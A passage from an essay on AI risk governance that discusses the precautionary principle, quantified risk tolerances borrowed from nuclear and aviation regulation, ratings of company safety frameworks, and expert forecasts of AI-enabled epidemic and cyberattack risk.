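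Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, stood by his conclusion, and later work has made it harder to reject. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved similar theorems for people who cannot compare some outcomes in value or some events in likelihood. He dropped Dominance and Total order, and weakened Archimedes to the claim that, for at least one pair of options, it is acceptable to choose the one significantly more likely to end in catastrophe.

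Stewart's theorem is more general than Peterson's, but I would not summarize it as "precaution is incoherent", because it shows little more than that nobody can always refuse a significantly higher chance of catastrophe and also sometimes accept one.

 

That still matters for AI developers, because any company that releases a capable model without every available safeguard accepts a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe in return for something else. A developer that wants to call itself precautionary therefore needs a version of the precautionary principle that allows trade-offs. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers two ways to allow them and finds a problem with each.

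People could ignore differences in likelihood that are too small to matter. A company that does this might prefer each new model to the one before, because it is slightly more useful and only negligibly more dangerous. After twenty releases, the latest model may be far more dangerous than the first. The company should then prefer the first model to the twentieth, even though it preferred each model to its predecessor. OpenAI had this kind of drift in mind when it treated ChatGPT agent as High on the grounds that minor improvements can add up.

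Alternatively, people could accept any catastrophic risk below a certain level. Stefánsson shows that they then can't judge policies or products one at a time, since several acceptable risks may be unacceptable together. They would have to assess at once everything they will ever consider, which nobody can do. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, add that ignoring small risks can even mean ignoring someone's certain death, if the person might die in thousands of different ways, each very unlikely.

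Stefánsson also doubts that decision-makers are ever completely ignorant of how likely things are. Someone considering whether to cool the planet artificially may have good reason to think that doing so would make a climate catastrophe less likely, without knowing by how much. It would be unreasonable to ignore that information. It would be just as unreasonable for a developer to ignore the fact that a model troubleshoots experiments better than the last one did.

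### Deciding with a set of probabilities

One way to use such partial information is to work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave this approach its standard form. The decision-maker has a set $P$ of probabilities, works out the expected value of each option under every probability in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest:

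$$\max_{f} \; \min_{p \in P} \; E_p[u(f)]$$

Here $f$ is an option, $u(f)$ is how good its outcome is, and $E_p$ is the average according to the probability $p$.

Suppose that experts' estimates of the yearly chance of catastrophe run from 0.01% to 1%, and that the filters from the earlier example break even at 0.1%. The expected yearly losses in millions of dollars are:

| | If the chance is 0.01% | If the chance is 1% |
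|---|---|---|
| No filters | 10 | 1,000 |
| Filters | 55 | 550 |

The worst figure is $1 billion without the filters and $550 million with them, so the developer adds the filters. Ordinary maximin gave the opposite answer because it did not account for the filters making a catastrophe less likely.

Someone still had to decide whose estimates to include, even though the developer did not have to decide which expert is right. In this example, only the highest estimate affects the choice. If the expert who said 1% dropped out and the next highest estimate were 0.08%, the developer would leave the filters out. If 49 experts said 0.01% and one said 1%, a developer who used the average, about 0.03%, would also leave the filters out. Guarding against the worst estimate lets one expert outweigh the other 49, and a company that dislikes the result can question that expert's credentials.

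The rule can also lead to drastic choices. Suppose withholding the model would cost $400 million a year and eliminate the danger. At 1%, that is cheaper than releasing it with filters, so the developer would withhold it. At 0.1%, releasing it would have an expected loss of only $100 million, with or without filters.

Stewart discusses a less extreme approach, which builds on work by the philosopher Isaac Levi. The decision-maker keeps only the options that are best under at least one probability in the set, then uses precaution to choose among them. With estimates from 0.01% to 1%, adding the filters and leaving them out both remain options, and a cautious developer adds them. If every estimate were below 0.1%, leaving them out would be the only option left, and even a cautious developer would do so.

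Sets of probabilities also change what outsiders can infer from a decision. A developer who guards against the worst estimate will add the filters if it takes seriously even one estimate that puts the chance of catastrophe above 0.1%, so adding them doesn't show that it believes the chance is that high. It will leave them out only if it thinks every credible estimate is below 0.1%, which is a much stronger claim. Critics who want to know what a precautionary developer believes would therefore learn more from the safeguards it declines than from the ones it adds.

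Better estimates would not necessarily end the disagreement. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One is dislike of unknown probabilities, which would matter less as the estimates improved. The other is the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are exact. The paper argues that the second reason is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. Someone who accepts it might add the filters even if the probability of harm were well established at 0.05%.

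### How sure an evaluator has to be

Evaluators face a related problem when they decide whether their evidence is strong enough. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that scientists can't avoid judging how much such mistakes matter, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis and accepting one means deciding that the evidence is sufficient. People should want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had been willing to accept before they detonated the first atomic bomb.

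The filter example shows how this affects a verdict on an AI model. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If a model with the capability would have a 1% yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, the filters are worth adding whenever the capability is more than 10% likely, so the evaluator should treat the model as dangerous. If that yearly chance were 0.2%, the filters would be worth adding only when the capability is more than 50% likely, so the evaluator should treat the model as safe on the same test results.

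Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof suits them all. A developer choosing filters might act on a 25% chance of a dangerous capability, while a government considering a ban might want to be much surer.

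Rudner had already considered this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 25% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 25%, and has judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can respond that being 25% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. That seems right for a private opinion but is less convincing for a published figure, since the evaluator must still decide when to stop testing and how precisely to report.

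In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, and argues that they make value judgments because they have to communicate their results. When Anthropic described a risk as "low rather than very low", somebody had to decide where to draw the line between the two. Whoever drew it could reasonably consider the consequences of misleading readers in either direction.

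In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas defends a wider role for values, arguing that scientists should consider the consequences of error throughout their work, including when they choose methods and interpret data. But those consequences may only affect how much evidence scientists demand, not substitute for it. An evaluator may run extra tests before clearing a model in biology, because a missed danger could kill many people, but may not lower the score of a worrying answer because a delay would be expensive.

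Evaluators who report only a score still have to make these choices. SecureBio's virology score for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been lower if it had counted refusals as wrong answers, and training the model not to refuse might have produced yet another score. Readers can allow for SecureBio's choice because SecureBio disclosed it.

A probability is more useful than a score to someone deciding on safeguards, but it also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. A verdict such as "below the threshold" is the easiest to act on but the least transparent, because it also includes a judgment about which mistake would be worse. Evaluators could reasonably publish the score, their methods and a rough range of probabilities, and leave the verdict to someone accountable for the consequences. Under the company frameworks, though, the people who judge how much harm a false alarm would do are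 often those it would harm.

Treating a model as dangerous is also different from believing that it is. Toxicologists often divide a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 to set an acceptable dose for people, though they don't believe that people are 100 times as sensitive. The factor is a default safety margin, used until better information arrives. Anthropic's rule for models that it could not clear works in much the same way. Such a default doesn't require a probability for each new case, but someone still has to choose the margin.

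### What a precautionary rule has to specify

A developer could write a precautionary rule without mentioning probability. For example, it could promise that once testers have seen a model complete a step at which most attackers fail, it will add any safeguard that costs less than $50 million a year and would halve the damage from a threat that could kill 10,000 people. Outsiders could check whether the developer kept the promise. Nobody would need a calibrated estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is the hardest number to produce.

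The condition about what testers have seen is a standard of plausibility, which almost everyone who defends precaution wants. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by factors such as precedent, analogy with known cases and fit with existing knowledge, and stresses that a plausible threat need not be probable. This keeps probability out of the rule, but a company following it could spend its whole safety budget on well-understood threats that almost never happen.

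Setting the threshold at 10,000 deaths is a judgment about severity. Gardiner needs such a judgment to identify unacceptable outcomes, and Peterson needs one to identify fatal outcomes. A lower threshold would include many more threats, and people who disagree about where to set it may be disagreeing about values that no evaluation can settle.

The $50 million limit takes cost into account, as "cost-effective" does in the Rio Declaration. It also brings back probability in a looser form, because the break-even chance for a $100 billion catastrophe is again 0.1% a year. A company that guards against the worst credible estimate doesn't have to say which estimate is correct, but it must explain why it considers 0.1% credible.

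## The demand for explicit, quantified risk tolerances

A company that can explain why it finds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe credible could also say whether it accepts that risk. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses developers' risk management, wants every developer to state publicly, as a number, how much risk it will accept. It argues that developers who set a capability threshold are already "picking an implicit quantitative risk tolerance", whether or not they realise it.

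### The argument about hidden tolerances

SaferAI illustrates this with an imagined conversation, which it says resembles many real ones. In it, two people discuss whether Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections are enough for a model that has reached the matching capability threshold. The first thinks such a model is too dangerous because, even with the protections, it is quite likely to be misused in a way that could kill more than a million people. The second puts the chance of this at about 5%. When the first asks whether that is acceptable, the second says yes, because nobody could get it much lower and holding back would be at least as risky.

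The two disagreed about how likely the disaster was and how much risk is worth taking, although at first they seemed to disagree about whether certain safeguards suited a certain level of ability. Another virology test might help them estimate the likelihood, but it could not settle how much risk to take. SaferAI thinks many disputes about thresholds are like this. A developer that publishes only a threshold and a list of safeguards hides the disagreement and gives critics no stated reasoning to argue against.

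SaferAI suspects that some developers already make such estimates but keep them private because the numbers would seem unserious. If so, the estimates may depend on a few experts and threat models, and competition may push them downwards without outsiders noticing.

The conversation also shows that a percentage alone can leave out a lot. The second speaker doesn't say whether 5% is the chance per year or over the model's lifetime. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years would be about 40%. A 5% chance of a million deaths also means 50,000 expected deaths, which the speaker might be less willing to call acceptable.

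SaferAI overstates its case when it says that developers have picked a quantity of risk, because developers with very different beliefs about the danger could adopt the same trigger rule, such as the one in the filter example. A developer may accept whatever risk remains below its threshold without any idea how large that risk is, though this is hardly more reassuring than picking a quantity.

### From a tolerance to a safeguard target

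*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) turns SaferAI's argument into a procedure. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, ideally expressed as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a harmful event in words and limit only its probability. The paper's example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

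That example leaves out how much damage counts and whose models the limit covers. If ten developers each used up the full 10%, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be about 65% a year. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so each company would need to know its share of the total, which no company can decide alone.

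Next, the developer builds risk models, which break each route to harm into steps. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes. In an AI risk model, one step might be a criminal group using a language model to find software flaws. Experts then estimate how likely each step is.

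Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. This could be done in a Delphi survey, where experts answer separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. A test made of those tasks would have a real-world meaning that ordinary benchmarks lack.

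Finally, the developer sets paired thresholds for a "key risk indicator", such as the score on those hacking tasks, and a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second. If they can't, development stops until they can.

The tolerance links the two. Adding safeguards to the simple risk rule from earlier, and measuring harm in dollars, gives

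$$(1 - r) \times N \times \Delta p \times D \leq R^*$$

where $N$, $\Delta p$ and $R^*$ are again the yearly attempts, the model's effect on each one's chance of success and the tolerance, $r$ is the share of harm that safeguards prevent, and $D$ is the damage from a success. Suppose that 50 groups attempt a certain cyberattack each year, a successful attack costs $1 billion, and the model raises each group's chance by 2 percentage points. The expected extra damage without safeguards is $1 billion a year. A developer that tolerates $100 million then needs safeguards that prevent 90% of it.

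A developer that can estimate $N$ and $D$ can calculate any one of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard target from the other two. If a later model raises each group's chance by 4 points, the safeguards have to prevent 95% of the damage. If the best available safeguards prevent only 80%, the developer can release only models that add 1 point or less. Campos and colleagues expect the second case to be common, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can more easily limit what a model can do.

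The formula can also be used to calculate how much damage a developer's threshold and safeguard target imply it will tolerate. A developer that accepts a 2-point increase with 90% effective safeguards is tolerating $100 million of damage a year if 50 groups try the attack, and $1 billion if 500 do. If it sets only a threshold and a safeguard target, it never has to state which amount it accepts.

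Most of the work in this procedure can be done before the final training run. The developer can set the tolerance, build the risk models, choose the paired thresholds and forecast which safeguards it will need. Once the model exists, the developer still has to measure its abilities and search for dangers that nobody predicted, but it could then act on a score about as quickly as it does under the trigger approach.

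### Limits in other industries

Regulators in older industries have published numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected several, and their units matter as much as their size:

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
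| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The aviation limit would mean one such failure in about 114,000 years for a single aircraft that never landed, but one about every 11 years for 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times. An AI limit would similarly need a unit, such as a year's use of one model or of all the industry's models.

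The UK nuclear limits leave a wide band between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk. In many industries, operators in this band must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics consider this principle vague and say it can stifle innovation. But it means that a company can't stop improving safety just because its risk is under the upper limit.

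For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000. Part of the gap may reflect the different activities they cover, since regulators usually set stricter limits for a narrower set of dangers. But Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. An AI developer who wanted to borrow an established limit would find several conflicting ones.

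Dutch nuclear regulators make a further choice that a single figure can obscure. They limit the yearly probability of an accident that kills $10 \times N$ people to

$$\frac{10^{-5}}{N^2}$$

The Dutch rule allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 deaths, but only a 1 in 1 billion chance of 1,000 deaths. The permitted probability falls by a factor of 10,000 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 100, because the rule treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. A tolerance that simply multiplies probability by severity treats a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths the same as a 1 in 1 million chance of a million deaths. This difference matters a great deal for AI, where people worry most about the largest disasters.

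If the second speaker's 5% in SaferAI's imagined conversation is a yearly chance, it is 500 times the probability that British regulators consider unacceptable for dangerous transport. It is also the chance of a disaster that kills a thousand times as many people as the one the regulators' limit covers. Campos and colleagues would let AI developers depart from such norms only with a justification, such as a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

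There is no settled way to do that analysis. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and they measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific discoveries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty.

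Some experts doubt that the comparison with older industries is useful. At the AI Action Summit in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, brought AI specialists together with people from nuclear power and aviation. Some participants warned that the risks of AI systems are hard to estimate because the systems are new, change constantly and can do so many things. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing limits for it. The nuclear precedent is a good reason to start the discussion early, but it doesn't show that the first estimates will be good enough to compare with a limit.

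AI models have so many uses that it's hard to decide which harms to count, even before anyone estimates a probability. People sometimes compare the models to electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee or answer for everything that customers do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already handles this problem, because causing a harm isn't always enough to make someone liable for it. For example, a regulator could count harm by malicious users and exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

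The limit would also have to specify where and over what period harm counts. US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and to the wider population within 50 miles, but someone could use an AI model to cause harm anywhere. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit the business year, but it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

### How the safety frameworks score

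SaferAI has checked whether companies' published policies contain anything like a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while almost all the other companies scored below 10%. Meta came first because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. No company gave a tolerance that combined probability with severity, and none described how it had chosen one or asked the public about it.

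Stelling and colleagues also imagined a framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion. It would get 75% for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerances. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but none has a risk tolerance that would be a good one to copy.

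These scores warrant some caution because SaferAI derived the criteria from its own proposal, so a company that rejects quantified tolerances will score badly even if it has sound reasons. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, and they scored companies on their written policies rather than their conduct. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since been replaced. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The finding that no company states a probability depends much less on how SaferAI weighted its criteria, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

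The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) found much the same gap. It covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. A panel of seven experts graded safety frameworks, giving Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D, and the four companies with no published framework a D− or an F. The index does not grade risk tolerance separately, but it says that thresholds are "rarely quantitative" and advises Anthropic to adopt quantitative ones tied to risk. It also describes tolerances and paired indicators in much the same terms as SaferAI, so the two ratings are not fully independent.

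The index shows what the five companies with frameworks say about the harm they want to prevent:

| Company | Severity | Greatest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage | No figure |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure |
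| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | No figure; the risk must be "foreseeable and non-trivial" to count |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, without a number | No figure |
| Meta | Descriptions of catastrophic outcomes | No figure |

Anthropic's entry comes from a separate compliance document with definitions close to those in recent US state laws. Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic" for more extreme dangers, such as threats to humanity's existence. Even the severity figures are hard to compare. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the death threshold in Anthropic's compliance document and xAI's policy but fall far below OpenAI's.

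Companies can also publish numbers that don't limit risk. xAI set a 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted questions and required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In its 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied these limits to any specific threat or safeguard.

### The compromise

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would give tolerances a smaller role, using them to help set the capability thresholds that guide most decisions. To set a threshold, a company would build risk models, starting with a few important scenarios, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed its tolerance. US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to help decide what new requirements power plants need.

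This resembles SaferAI's procedure, since both begin with a tolerance and end with a test score that triggers safeguards. They differ mainly in how binding the tolerance is. SaferAI wants companies to commit to staying below it and to stop development if their safeguards fall short. Koessler and colleagues treat it as one consideration among several. Under their approach, a company might learn that a capability threshold allows more risk than it tolerates and still keep the threshold, because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate.

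That flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company could always find a reason to distrust an inconvenient estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest consequences that stop short of an automatic ban. If the estimated risk is above the tolerance, the company might be required to run more thorough tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. It might also have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release, so that it could not dismiss the estimate privately.

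A tolerance can also reveal gradual changes that a capability threshold may miss. Many developers judge marginal risk, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. When the baseline moves, it can hide a build-up of small increases in risk, which was OpenAI's worry about ChatGPT agent. Koessler and colleagues add that companies could all behave recklessly, each partly because it expects the others to. A fixed limit on total risk would eventually stop this, though someone would have to add up the risks from all the companies.

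### Manipulation and false precision

A company that knows its risk tolerance also knows how low its risk estimate must be for it to release a model, so it may be tempted to produce that estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates and that outside experts help make them. They also suggest asking different assessors about different steps of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, so that nobody controls the final estimate.

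Splitting the work helps only if the assessors have no reason to please the company. If five of them each lower their estimate by a fifth, the product is about a third of what it should be ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Companies can skew capability tests too, but an outside evaluator with access to the model can rerun a test, whereas nobody can repeat an expert's judgement about how many terrorists will try to make a weapon. This risk of manipulation is a good reason to keep capability thresholds even after a company has set a tolerance.

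The worry about false precision applies more to estimates than to tolerances. A tolerance is a choice, like a speed limit, and can be exact even if nobody can measure the risk exactly. But an imprecise estimate can be hard to compare with a tolerance. If the estimated yearly chance of catastrophe runs from 0.01% to 1% and the tolerance is 0.1%, a company could report being under or over the limit, depending on which part of the range it uses.

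So a company has to decide in advance how to treat the uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse. If the company in the example promised to compare the top of the range with its tolerance, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. Without such a promise, even a very precise tolerance would do little to determine what the company must do.

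People may also overlook the value judgements in a probabilistic limit because it is a number, as participants at the summit meeting held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD warned. Few readers would notice, for instance, that the Dutch formula contains a judgement about how much worse large accidents are. Publishing the reasons along with the number would help. Vague words aren't better, since a company that calls a risk "acceptable" has made the same kind of judgement and explained less of it.

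### Who may choose the tolerance

Companies may have no right to decide how much risk other people should bear. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set a limit, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Campos and colleagues agree and point to aviation, where the government, not airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures.

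This is a strong objection to letting companies have the final say, but it applies equally to tolerances they never state. A company that leaves out the number still makes the decision itself, and others find it harder to challenge. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to state their tolerances until regulators set them, and to consult the public and regulators when doing so.

A stated tolerance could still do harm if people treated it as legitimate merely because a company had published it. Regulators often copy existing limits, so a high tolerance from a large developer could become the starting point for the industry. Competitors might adopt it too, since several frameworks already let companies relax their requirements if rivals have weaker ones. These dangers are greatest if a company publishes a figure without its reasoning and nobody with authority reviews it.

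US nuclear regulators consulted the public on their safety goals, and Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that would bring different groups together to advise on AI limits. The gap between the British and Swiss limits suggests that public involvement would not guarantee a single answer. A national regulator's choice would also affect people in other countries, who could be harmed by a misused model but have no vote where its developer is based.

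Even so, voters can eventually replace the government that appoints a regulator, but not a company's board. A regulator that set the limit would also have to check whether companies stayed within it. Koessler and colleagues expect this to take considerable expertise, and think regulators may need to produce their own risk estimates.

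## Whether usable risk numbers can be produced

A risk tolerance is useful only if someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the tolerance. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet estimate AI risks reliably. Researchers have since published estimates for epidemics and cyberattacks, and events have already tested some of the assumptions behind them.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

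The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

The institute then asked how this would change if AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert's forecast rose by 1.2 percentage points to 1.5%, and the generalists answered similarly. That increase means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, because an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to count. A developer could compare that figure directly with a risk tolerance, which it can't do with a virology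 score.

Experts in the survey also estimated how well safeguards would work. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But developers can't credit the whole reduction to their own safeguards, because the screening requirements depend on governments.

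The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The experts predicted that a high score on a written test would raise the risk to 1.5%, but that enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus would raise it only to 1.25%. They may have thought that a model with such a score would also help trained virologists, who are more dangerous than novices. Or they may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

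The rise to 1.5% may also reflect more than the marginal risk from one model. Respondents who learn that AI will match top virologists by early 2026 may raise their forecasts partly because they conclude that the whole field is moving faster than expected. Withholding one model would not remove that part of the risk.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' earlier answers implied that they should then have raised their forecast for 2028 to around 1.5%. Later that year, Parry and colleagues at the same institute surveyed a partly different mix of specialists and forecasters, and the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score.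 Still, it suggests that people may overstate how much a test result would change their minds.

Disagreement among the respondents is a bigger problem for using the median. In the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If a company tolerated a 0.1% yearly risk of such outbreaks, a quarter of the respondents would put the risk at a twentieth of that limit or less, and another quarter would put it at ten times the limit or more. The range narrowed considerably after the respondents saw the results of the laboratory trial with novices, but they also saw each other's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group.

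The trial allowed a rare test of the forecasters' accuracy. The generalists expected 8% of novices to finish the core tasks without AI and 16% with it, while the virologists expected 30% and 40%. The actual figures were about 7% and 5%, so the virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the most about laboratory work. A developer that asks only virologists for a risk estimate may therefore get one that is too high. But the 15 most accurate respondents put the chance of an outbreak at 0.18%, not far below everyone else's 0.3%. Choosing better forecasters would therefore have changed the outbreak estimate much less than it would have changed the predictions about the trial.

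### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

A survey respondent can give a number without showing how it came about. SaferAI tried to make each step visible. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from an amateur who sends fraudulent invoices to a state agency that steals missile designs. Each model estimates yearly damage as

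$$A \times m \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k) \times D$$

where $A$ is the number of attackers, $m$ is how many attacks each one attempts in a year, $D$ is the damage from a success, and the $p$ terms are the chances of completing each stage after completing the one before. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, which includes getting in, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and stealing data.

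Small changes compound quickly in this formula. Suppose that 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, each attack must get through five stages with a 60% chance of success at each, and a successful attack costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is about $78 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each stage to 70%, and raises the number of groups, the attacks per group and the cost per successful attack by a fifth each, the expected damage rises to about $290 million. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who is slightly too pessimistic about each of these numbers can produce an estimate nearly four times too high.

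Murray and colleagues first used reports of past attacks to estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers got no useful help from AI. A specialist reviewed each model. The team then linked the quantities to two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI that could do every task up to a given level.

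Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten quantities for a ransomware attack on a small company, at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates in all. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set.

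The process took so much of the experts' time that the researchers used it for only one of the nine models. For the others, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible values. Finally, they ran a simulation that repeatedly picked an expert, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplied the values. This produced a distribution of expected yearly losses.

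In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, and an AI that could do every benchmark task would raise it considerably more. For the ransomware attack, the human experts' answers implied much larger increases than Claude's did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results simulated from the experts' answers were so skewed that their average lay above the middle half of them. A few extreme outcomes therefore accounted for much of the expected loss, and a company that looked only at typical outcomes would miss them.

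In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Claude had reasoned that current tools might get in a skilled attacker's way, but the statistics also played a part. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues calculated the average as

$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose the three values without AI are 1, 2 and 30, which have a weighted average of 6.5. If Claude gives 1, 2.5 and 6 for attackers with AI, the weighted average is about 2.8. The most likely value has gone up, but the average has more than halved because Claude gave a narrower range. Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude often narrowed the range in this way. A developer that relied on the average could wrongly conclude that its model made the world safer.

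The human answers had flaws too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Experts whose answers were far from the group's were not reliably less confident than the rest.

The models also leave out much of what a release decision depends on. They assume that defenders don't respond and that attackers have full access to the AI, so they exclude the effects of filters and account bans. The nine scenarios don't cover all cybercrime, so nobody can compare their total with a risk tolerance. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that specialists can find the estimate they disagree with, which is harder with a verdict such as "low risk".

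Cybercrime is at least common enough for errors in such forecasts to show. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses then barely change, something in the model must be wrong. The paper adds that there is still little data linking actual losses to AI, so nobody has yet run a convincing test of this kind.

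Experiments can replace some of the guesses. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) examines AI's help with hacking through a human uplift study, the same general method as the biology trial. Such studies can measure how much current models help, but they can't include real state attackers or models that don't exist yet.

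### A forecast of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) made more use of history in examining malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. Two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. Both used powerful attack tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits" and think the difficulty of making them is the main thing preventing more attacks.

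They surveyed about 20 cybersecurity experts and generalist forecasters, mostly during the second half of 2025. The respondents imagined a study which found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make an elite exploit within three months. They also assumed that anyone could download the AI and use it without safeguards. Their median forecasts for 2026 were:

| | No further AI progress | AI enables elite exploits |
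|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | About 12% | 41% |
| Generalists: the same | About 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
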